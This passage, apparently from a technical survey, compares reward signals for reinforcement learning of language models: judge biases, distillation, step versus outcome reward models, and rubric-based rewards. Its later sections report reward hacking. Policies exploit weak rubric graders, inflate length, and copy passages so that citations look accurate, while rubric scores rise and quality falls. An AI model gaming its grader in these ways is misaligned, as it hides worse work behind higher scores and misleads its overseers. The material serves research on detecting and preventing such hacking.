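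The direction of a length bias now depends on the judge. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalised it, even when it was added to the better answer. A team that corrects for a preference for long answers without first checking that its judge has one could make the bias worse.

A scalar reward model reads one response at a time, so it can't have position bias itself. If the judge saw the responses in each training pair in random order, its position bias only adds noise to the labels. But if one model's responses always came first, the reward model could learn to favour that model's style. The size of the bias depends on the judge. When Huang, Qiu and Sala tested judges with 1 to 14 billion parameters on evenly matched pairs, reversing the order changed between 40% and 94% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For the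 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, it changed at most six verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

Judges tend to favour their own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce this bias by changing the responses' style and the judge's training data. If style is part of the cause, a reward model distilled from GPT-4 may reward any answer that sounds like GPT-4, and the policy will drift towards that style. Sampling responses from many models, as UltraFeedback did, makes the preference easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

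Distillation may add biases as well as pass them on. Lukassen and colleagues studied typed decision models, which are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer without writing anything. They are much like discriminative reward models, though they compare two responses at once. When a note claimed that most people preferred the worse response, a Qwen judge changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of not writing an explanation.

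A team that only counts changed verdicts will miss some of the damage. For several kinds of cue, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. GRPO can magnify such a shift. If four equally good explanations score 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, and the last scored higher only because of an irrelevant citation, its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer.

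### Calling the judge or copying it

A team with a fixed budget has three main options.

| Option | Use of the strong judge | Work per rollout | If the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the judge directly | On every rollout | Usually a written assessment by a large model | Edit the prompt |
| Distil to a scalar model | Once, to label training pairs | A single pass through a small model | Relabel and retrain |
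| Distil to a small generative judge | Once, to write training assessments | A written assessment by a small model | Edit the rubric if the model reads one, otherwise retrain |

In the most direct comparison, calling the judge during training worked better than distilling it. Lee and colleagues had the smallest PaLM 2 model rate each rollout from 1 to 10, and used the average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities, as the reward. They also distilled the same judge's preferences into a reward model. Human raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained directly on the judge's ratings to those from the policy trained with the reward model 60% of the time. The reward model was built on a PaLM 2 model of the same size, so scoring a rollout probably took about as much compute either way, and the direct method also avoided labelling preferences and training a reward model.

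This isn't conclusive, because the main reason to distil is that the judge is too large to call. In the same study, the policy trained directly by the small judge beat the untrained policy 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy whose reward model had learned from the largest PaLM 2 model. The gap is small and the evidence is indirect, since the two policies were never compared with each other, but the larger judge's advantage seems to have been lost in distillation. The summaries were short and written by 2023 models, so the result may not hold for harder tasks, where small judges make more mistakes.

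A team that calls the judge directly should ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared the two in GRPO training. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings and better test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the more capable judge, ratings produced better test scores in seven of eight comparisons.

The evidence on small generative judges covers how accurately they judge, not how well the policies trained with them perform. These judges make most sense when a team needs to read the assessments or change the rubric often. Otherwise, generating thousands of tokens per assessment can offset much of the savings from choosing a smaller model.

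A fast scorer can also decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a judge. Huang, Qiu and Sala combined their programs with a seven-billion-parameter judge this way. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher than with the judge alone, and the system ran 2.9 times as fast. They tested this on labelling pairs, not on training a policy. The scorer's confidence also doesn't reliably show which cases are clear. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42% and reversed many verdicts that had been confident. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, but a scorer could easily make this kind of error when judging a tutor that is supposed to sound encouraging.

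### Whether human labels are any better

Defenders of judge labels reply, with strong evidence, that people are noisy and biased too. Lee and colleagues cite 73–77% agreement between human annotators on summaries, close to PaLM 2's 78.0% agreement with human labels. However, they measured PaLM 2's agreement only on pairs where annotators had been confident, so the comparison favors the judge. People are also swayed by length. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses are over-represented among the winners in human preference data. For such reasons, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target rather than the truth.

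A better test is to train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then have people compare their responses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, neither significantly different from a tie. For harmlessness, they judged 88% of that policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels. On these tasks, at least, replacing human labels with AI labels did not measurably worsen the results. Mixing the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

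This test can't rule out a difference in how the errors are distributed. Annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when several people label each pair. A single judge tends to make the same mistake every time, so collecting more of its labels doesn't help, and the policy can learn to exploit the error. A second judge may not catch it. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues misled decision models and 2026 judges on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Human labels are therefore most valuable as a check on the judge, even for a team that uses none of them for training. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard for the labels themselves in medicine, law and employment.

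## Whether step scores still help on long and varied tasks

Most of the evidence for process reward models (PRMs) comes from maths, where a typical solution has about a dozen steps and a careful person can tell whether each one is right. The steps of a legal argument are harder to label, and a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. Advocates of step scores expect them to matter more on such tasks, because a single score at the end gives little information about any one step. Critics expect them to matter less, because a PRM has more chances to make a mistake when it scores more steps.

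### Four reward models compared

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) provides the most thorough comparison. It tests an ORM and a PRM in both discriminative and generative form, with all four built on the same base models. The discriminative PRM scores a solution by its weakest step. The generative models write 10 or 16 assessments of each solution and average the probability of a final "Yes". The generative PRM checks one step at a time and stops at the first error it finds.

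In maths, the results mostly agreed with earlier work. The models were trained on PRM800K's human labels and used to choose the best of 16 solutions. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than a majority vote at the smaller of two sizes. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead. However, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs on labels that counted a solution as correct only if people had approved every step, so the maths results don't show that outcome labels from answer matching are enough.

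The benchmark for other subjects was MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, from law and psychology to engineering. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each reward model chose one.

| Method of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single sample | 50.27% |
| Majority vote | 57.16% |
| Generative PRM | 64.26% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.38% |
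| Discriminative PRM | 65.55% |
| Generative ORM | 70.02% |
| Perfect selection | 86.05% |

The PRM no longer led the discriminative models, and the generative ORM was well ahead of all the other reward models. The pattern also held for solutions from four other language models and for reward models built on two other bases. Retuning the PRMs changed their scores by at most 1.5 points. The generative ORM also led on a graduate-level science test. On medical and legal exams, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. On those exams, the generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions from one language model and roughly tied with it on solutions from another.

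Some of the generative ORM's advantage over the discriminative models probably comes from extra computation, since it assesses every solution ten times. But the extra computation doesn't explain its lead over the generative PRM, which also writes ten assessments.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Lee and colleagues give two main explanations for the PRMs' weakness outside maths. One is that a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, as 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench do. PRM training usually ignores everything after the first error, so the model never learns to recognise a correction. Both PRMs judged these solutions badly, and their larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. The ORMs did better and improved with size.

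Lee and colleagues tested whether ORMs were memorising answers without using the working. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance fell sharply, so the ORMs were using the working.

The PRMs may have been right to mark these solutions down. The 15.3% includes any solution with a faulty step and a right answer, whether the writer noticed the fault or got lucky. The pupil's solution, with its instruction to "take 4 from both sides", would be included, and a PRM for tutoring should mark it down. MMLU-Pro measures only whether the selected answer is right, which favours models trained to predict that.

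### Errors that build up with length

Even without recoveries, a PRM that has to approve every step is more likely to reject a correct solution if it is long. Suppose the PRM approves each correct step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It then accepts a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit. But the proof assumes that the random part of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, which is nearly the conclusion itself. It also assumes that a right answer implies correct steps throughout, which excludes the recoveries described above. Finally, the proof multiplies the step scores, whereas the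 experiments used the lowest one.

The measurements partly support the argument. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. The effect of length on selecting answers is less clear. Across the 14 domains, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and +0.32 and +0.40 for the two ORMs. Only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant, since the threshold with 14 data points is about ±0.53.

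### Noisy step labels

The other explanation is the quality of the labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, rather than lawyers or doctors, labeled the steps in the MMLU-Pro solutions. It looked for the first bad step in each solution and was told to count a step as bad if it was wrong, off-topic or hard to verify. A correct but terse legal inference could therefore be labeled bad, and the discriminative PRM would learn nothing from the steps after it.

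Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human labels to test how much such label noise matters. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, while the generative PRM was more robust.

The generative PRM seems to have had a different problem. A judge wrote its training assessments, and the researchers kept an assessment only if its verdicts matched the labels up to the first error. If a judge agrees with each label 95% of the time, an assessment of five correct steps passes this filter 77% of the time, and one of thirty correct steps passes 21% of the time. The filter therefore removed mostly long solutions, and the model trained on much shorter examples than those in the test. For the generative ORM, only the final verdict had to match, so the researchers kept 171,780 assessments, compared with 94,156 for the PRM.

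This account is plausible but incomplete. Lee and colleagues replaced 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash and, separately, loosened the filter. More assessments passed the filter, but their lengths were hardly closer to those in the test, and selection didn't improve.

### What the comparison recommends

Lee and colleagues turn their findings into a guide:

| Situation | Recommended reward model |
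|---|---|
| Short solutions, clean step labels, little time for scoring | Discriminative PRM |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Generative ORM, or discriminative ORM if compute is short |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative ORM |
| Noisy step labels | Either ORM |
| Strict limits on compute or delay | Either discriminative model |
| Little training data | Either generative model |

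The last row gives results for reward models trained separately on each domain. The discriminative models became much less accurate with the smaller training sets, while the generative ones lost little accuracy.

Scoring a solution took 0.0005 seconds with either discriminative model, 0.0306 with the generative PRM and 0.0571 with the generative ORM. At those speeds, scoring the 5.3 million rollouts of the DeepSeek-R1 run would take 44 minutes with a discriminative model, 45 hours with the generative PRM and 84 hours with the generative ORM. Real reasoning rollouts are often far longer than these solutions, so scoring them would take more time. For best-of-16 selection, the generative ORM adds less than a second of computation per question.

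The guide applies to choosing among finished solutions. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the four models, so they couldn't tell which one a policy would learn to exploit, or whether step scores would speed up learning. They trained their verifiers by supervised imitation, not reinforcement learning, and used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. None of the verifiers could use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, to check a step.

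### What outcomes can teach in theory

A team can sometimes infer step rewards from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. Their method finds the step rewards that best explain the observed totals. Suppose steps A and B together earn 0.5, B and C earn 0.7, and A and C earn 0.6. The totals imply rewards of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. The team can then train on these inferred rewards as if someone had labelled each step.

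Ignoring a constant factor, their bound is

error in a policy's estimated reward ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of scored solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step in a given situation more often than the policy that produced the data. If C stays fixed, the number of solutions needed to guarantee a given error grows with the cube of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by 125. "No harder up to polynomial factors" can therefore still mean a large increase in the number of scored solutions needed.

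The proof also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Coverage is probably the condition that fails most easily. Suppose the old policy gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from an error. It completes 10 steps without a mistake in about one attempt in nine, but 50 steps in only about one in 70,000. A new policy that nearly always completes all 50 steps without a mistake would have a C of about 70,000, so the guarantee would be of little use.

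Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies this harder case. The paper asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether an early step was good or bad, if each later step blurs the difference:

outcomes needed ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d × Δ²)

Here d is the number of steps between the step being judged and the end, ε is the accepted testing error, and Δ² measures how different the good and bad cases are immediately after the step. η is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. Because η is below 1, the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with d. With Δ² at 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places from the end if η is 0.9, but only 32 places if it is 0.7.

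Running more rollouts from the same starting point has limited benefit when their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, they give no more information than ten independent rollouts would, however many a team runs.

How much the fading signal matters depends on why it fades. If later steps usually repair an early mistake, failing to detect the mistake lowers accuracy only slightly. If later steps usually fail even after a good opening, the opening is rarely rewarded, though every correct solution needs one. Step labels are much more valuable in that case because they let the policy learn the opening before it has mastered the later steps.

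Step scores may not be necessary at every step, though. Emadi shows that when all steps blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks best protect the step that is hardest to judge. With a horizon of 32 steps, a 100-step task would need only three intermediate checks.

### How many examples step labels save

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that training a verifier on solutions of n steps requires about n / ln n times as many labelled solutions with outcome labels as with step labels. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim applies when two policies can give the same answers by different reasoning, which is true of most language models.

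The proof's error bounds don't by themselves establish a gap of n / ln n. The thesis gives an upper bound on error with step labels and a lower bound with outcome labels, but for T training solutions both shrink at nearly the same rate, roughly n ln T / T. The claim therefore has to rest on a separate argument about how hard it is to find one hidden faulty step. According to the thesis, its absolute bounds are also too loose to be informative for large models.

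The measured result is more persuasive. On MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many solutions with outcome labels as with step labels. The theory predicted 5.4 times as many, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. But with 20-step solutions, a team using step labels would label about 15% as many solutions and apply up to 20 labels to each, so it could need three times as many individual labels.

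Wrong step labels also reduce the advantage. In Guo's analysis, if a share e of the step labels is wrong, the ratio is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². If 30% are wrong, the 20-step ratio falls from 6.7 to about 1.1. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the PRM's advantage disappeared when a language model supplied the labels.

The three theories seem to conflict, but they measure different things under different conditions.

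| Work | What it counts | Main condition | Cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Scored solutions for training a policy | The data cover what the new policy will do | At most a polynomial factor in length |
| Emadi | Outcomes for judging one early step | Every later step blurs the signal | Exponential in distance from the end |
| Guo | Labelled solutions for training a verifier | Different reasoning can give the same answers | About n / ln n times as many solutions |

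Guo's reduction by a factor of n / ln n is smaller than a factor of n, so it fits within the polynomial gap that Jia and colleagues allow. Emadi's exponential scaling arises where coverage deteriorates exponentially with length, which violates the condition that Jia and colleagues' guarantee depends on. If a team's current policy already completes the long task fairly often, outcome scores may be enough.

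### Training a small model on each kind of reward

Theories about sample size don't settle which reward trains a better policy. In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul tested this directly in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO, changing only the reward. The outcome reward checked the final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

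| Reward | Accuracy | Valid working |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.13% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | Not reported |
| Half and half | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |

Process rewards alone gave ten points more accuracy than outcome rewards alone, but the working got worse. Only 22% of the process-only model's solutions had valid working, the lowest share of any model tested, and their length was furthest from the reference. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that this model had more valid steps and came closer to the reference length. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed most of the problems with working and length, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

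These figures come from one run per reward, and the validity scores come from only 45 questions. The poor result for the mixture with 10% process reward may be due to chance, although Palandye and colleagues interpret it as a conflict between the two signals.

The experiment also tests something narrower than step scoring, because the process reward is a single number for the whole response and doesn't show which step is wrong. The policy gets partial credit, which lets it learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. This could explain the gain for such a weak model. A stronger model would have fewer of these groups, and so less to gain.

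DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, learned long reasoning using only outcome and format rewards. The two results are compatible if partial credit matters mainly when success is rare.

### Agents whose steps have visible effects

An agent works through a series of tool calls, such as opening a file, editing it and running the tests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, argues that a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer. One study it covers found that small models benefit from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learn faster from a simpler dense reward.

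Monte Carlo labelling is a common source of step labels in maths, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls it unreliable for agents and infeasible on complex, long tasks. The method involves restarting from intermediate steps. In maths, this only requires generating more text, but an agent may already have changed a database or sent an email, which can be hard to undo.

Agents also have an advantage over legal reasoning, because after most actions the environment returns something a judge can inspect. If a coding agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the error message shows that the step failed. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses this evidence. A PRM sees each action together with the state that followed, gives several independent verdicts, and adds their average to the outcome reward:

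reward for a step = outcome + average of the PRM's verdicts on that step

If a task succeeds and three verdicts on one step are 1, 1 and 0, the step earns 1.67. A step with three zeros in the same run earns 1. The algorithm compares each step with the step at the same position in other attempts. This is crude, because the fifth step in one attempt may occur in a completely different situation from the fifth in another, but *OpenClaw-RL* reports that it works. OpenClaw-RL builds on RLAnything, also from 2026, which consistently did better with combined rewards than with outcomes alone on text games, coding and controlling graphical interfaces.

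An action's visible effects don't show whether it was wise. An agent may need a failing test to reproduce a bug, and a command can succeed without advancing the task. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses a verifier to check the agent's intermediate results against the task's conditions and the recorded evidence, and keeps this process reward separate from the reward for the final answer.

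*AttnSR* (2026) estimates which steps mattered without a step judge, by tracing the policy's attention back from the final response. Attention is the set of internal weights that govern how much each part of the text influences later parts. The steps that mattered earn extra reward if the attempt ended better than a running average and a penalty if it ended worse. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, this improved results at every checkpoint and needed 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. The benefit depended on which steps got the reward, not just on adding more reward. But attention measures a step's influence rather than its correctness, so a sound step that shaped a failed attempt would still earn a penalty.

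The agent results favour step rewards more clearly than the MMLU-Pro comparison does. Two likely reasons are better evidence about each step and the difference between training and selection. Most of the agent results also come from researchers who tested their own methods without comparing them against a strong generative ORM.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train the same policy on tasks where a program can check every step exactly, such as planning puzzles where a solver can compute the distance to the goal after each move. The tasks would range from 10 to 200 steps. One set of runs would reward only the final result, a second would reward each step as it occurs, and a third would average the same step scores into one reward for the whole attempt. Further runs would use an ORM and a PRM trained on the same solutions, each in discriminative and generative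 form. Every method would use the same total compute, including compute for scoring, and would be run with several random seeds.

The researchers would then corrupt a known share of the step labels, both at random and with the consistent mistakes a language model makes. If advocates of step scores are right, the scores' advantage with clean labels should grow with the length of the task. If Lee and colleagues have found the main obstacle, that advantage should shrink as the labels get noisier, and fastest on the longest tasks. If training the policy on the averaged verdicts works as well as rewarding individual steps, any advantage comes from partial credit, and a team could get the same benefit from a test suite by scoring how many tests pass.

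## What to reward when no answer can be checked

Step scores and outcome scores are easiest to trust when correctness can be checked with a program or an answer key. Many requests can't be checked this way, though some come much closer than others. The table orders tasks by how fully anyone can check the response.

| What someone can check | Example | Reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer, or a set of tests | Solve 5x − 4 = 2x + 8 | A checker |
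| Agreement with a reference answer that needs interpretation | Explain why ice floats | A judge or learned verifier that reads the reference |
| Criteria that an expert can list | Advise a patient about a medicine | A judge that marks a rubric |
| Only whether people like it | Write a bedtime story | A preference model |

A reference answer can give the judge information that the policy doesn't have. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy receives only a scientific question, while the judge also receives a passage from the question's source document. The judge can then compare the response with the passage without relying on its own scientific knowledge.

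One request can belong in several rows. The pupil's equation has an exact answer, a teacher could list the faults to avoid in explaining it, and whether the explanation sounds kind is partly a matter of taste. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles such requests by using a program to verify some criteria and a judge to assess the rest. If a program can verify every criterion, the method reduces to ordinary checker rewards.

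Researchers disagree about how far down the table explicit criteria remain useful. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference models need many comparisons and tend to overfit to length, formatting and the annotators' biases. A team can read and edit written criteria and change them from prompt to prompt, whereas the heads of a multi-head model are fixed. Others argue that people can often recognise a good response without being able to list what makes it good.

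### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric for this prompt might have four criteria, one of them negative.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +3 | Not met | Not met |
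| Explains when a headache needs urgent care | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin for the pain | −4 | Met | Not met |

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum over the criteria. Many projects also divide by the positive weights, so that a perfect answer scores 1:

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

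Answer A scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Answer B, which leaves out the dangerous advice about aspirin, scores 0.7.

Other projects give credit for avoiding a fault and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 14. Answer A then scores 7/14 = 0.50 and answer B scores 11/14 = 0.79. GRPO gives the same advantages either way, because the change shifts and rescales every score in a group equally. The choice of rule matters more when a team filters data by a score threshold, since an empty answer scores 0 under the first rule and 0.29 under the second.

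### Rubrics against a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models read a reference answer to each prompt and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses, and GRPO trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study compared three ways of using criteria:

- explicit, where the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds the weights (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall)
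- implicit, where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10
- predefined, where every prompt has the same generic criteria.

The implicit version did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%. The generic criteria did worse because they missed what each prompt required.

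A smaller experiment helps to show where the gains came from. It trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

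Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it by another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. That rubric's main advantage is that it needed no reference answer.

The study's design favours rubrics in two ways. HealthBench scores responses by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the main results, so a policy that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini rates highly would also have scored well on the test. Neither problem affects the GPQA gain, but that gain is smaller. The baselines also included no preference model, so the study shows that criteria improve a judge's ratings, but not that they work better than overall preference. The success of the implicit version suggests that criteria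 may work best as guidance for an overall judgment.

### Why mistakes about the best responses cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which of a reward model's errors do the most damage. In the standard theory, training with a penalty for drifting from the original policy leads to this result:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

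A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Because the reward is in an exponent, training concentrates the policy on the responses the reward model ranks highest. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of that ranking and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth.

Their formula gives the trained policy a 90.0% win rate against the original policy when the reward model is perfect and β is the same. If the reward model reverses the ranking of the worse half of responses, the win rate is still 89.8%, because the trained policy hardly ever writes those responses. If the reward model reverses the better half instead, the win rate falls to 59.5%.

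Ordinary rubrics are weak at telling strong responses apart, since these often meet all the obvious criteria. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses correctly diagnosed a clot in a vein behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and rewrote the rubric, adding, among other things, a requirement to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under the new rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

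The full method repeats this step. Each time, it scores a pool of responses with the current rubric and prompts GPT-4.1 for criteria that distinguish the top two. The best version drew its pool from 16 leading models. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen base model with each rubric and measured its win rate against the finished model Qwen's developers had built on the same base.

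| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics did not decline until late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found rubric refinement to be the strongest of the older methods for a three-billion-parameter policy.

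The rubrics remain poor at distinguishing between strong responses, which is their most important task according to the theory. The initial rubrics picked the response GPT-4.1 preferred in 40.3% of pairs of strong responses, and the most refined rubrics did so in 47.9%, with ties counted as failures. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of refinement, but it can't show whether people would agree with GPT-4.1.

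### Policies that learn to satisfy the grader

A policy can raise its rubric score by producing responses that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also from Scale AI, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen policies on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics.

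The criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit were checked every 25 training steps. The exploitation rate is the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and 39 of them are rejected by all three members, the rate is 39%.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both medical policies started with a HealthBench score of 0.214. The one with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the one with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the smaller one did.

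A check before training would not have predicted this. On the untrained policy's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, but by the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. With the warfarin rubric, for example, a grader may accept a warning alone when the criterion also asks for the reason. It may infer a warning about bleeding from an answer that says only "ask a pharmacist about painkillers". Or it may accept a statement that ibuprofen upsets the stomach as close enough to the bleeding warning. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first group, and Zhang and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics already require it.

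Few teams can afford to run a panel of three leading models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable each response becomes when they remove the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak graders' scores kept rising almost to the end, so a team that relied on them would have trained for too long.

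Implementation details can also make a reward exploitable. *Writer-R1* (2026), which uses rubrics to train a model for open-ended writing, assigns a reward of 0.4 when the scoring call fails or returns no valid score. A response that caused either failure would therefore earn more than a poor response scored below 0.4.

### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Better grading can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel reached a clear majority in both comparisons on 432 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 373 of these when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it didn't.

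When responses were rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Overall quality fell by about one point, compared with more than two for the policy trained with the weak grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the balance of the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer about warfarin, but can't foresee every false or irrelevant sentence that a policy might add. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly.

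This is strong evidence that a rubric score can rise while quality falls, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer the untrained model. The judges in the comparison without a rubric still had general criteria, because their prompt included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down padding. Each configuration also had only one training run, and the link with the balance of criteria is a correlation.

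Training doesn't always make responses longer either. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that tested instruction-following, with about seven expert criteria each. The number of validation responses with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell by a third. Criteria about following instructions probably reward added facts less than medical criteria do.

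### Rubrics and weights that change during training

One way to address these problems is to keep updating the rubric as the policy finds new ways to exploit it. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) does this for an eight-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Each prompt starts with criteria based on web search results, and these apply throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest rollouts and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric had missed, and negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

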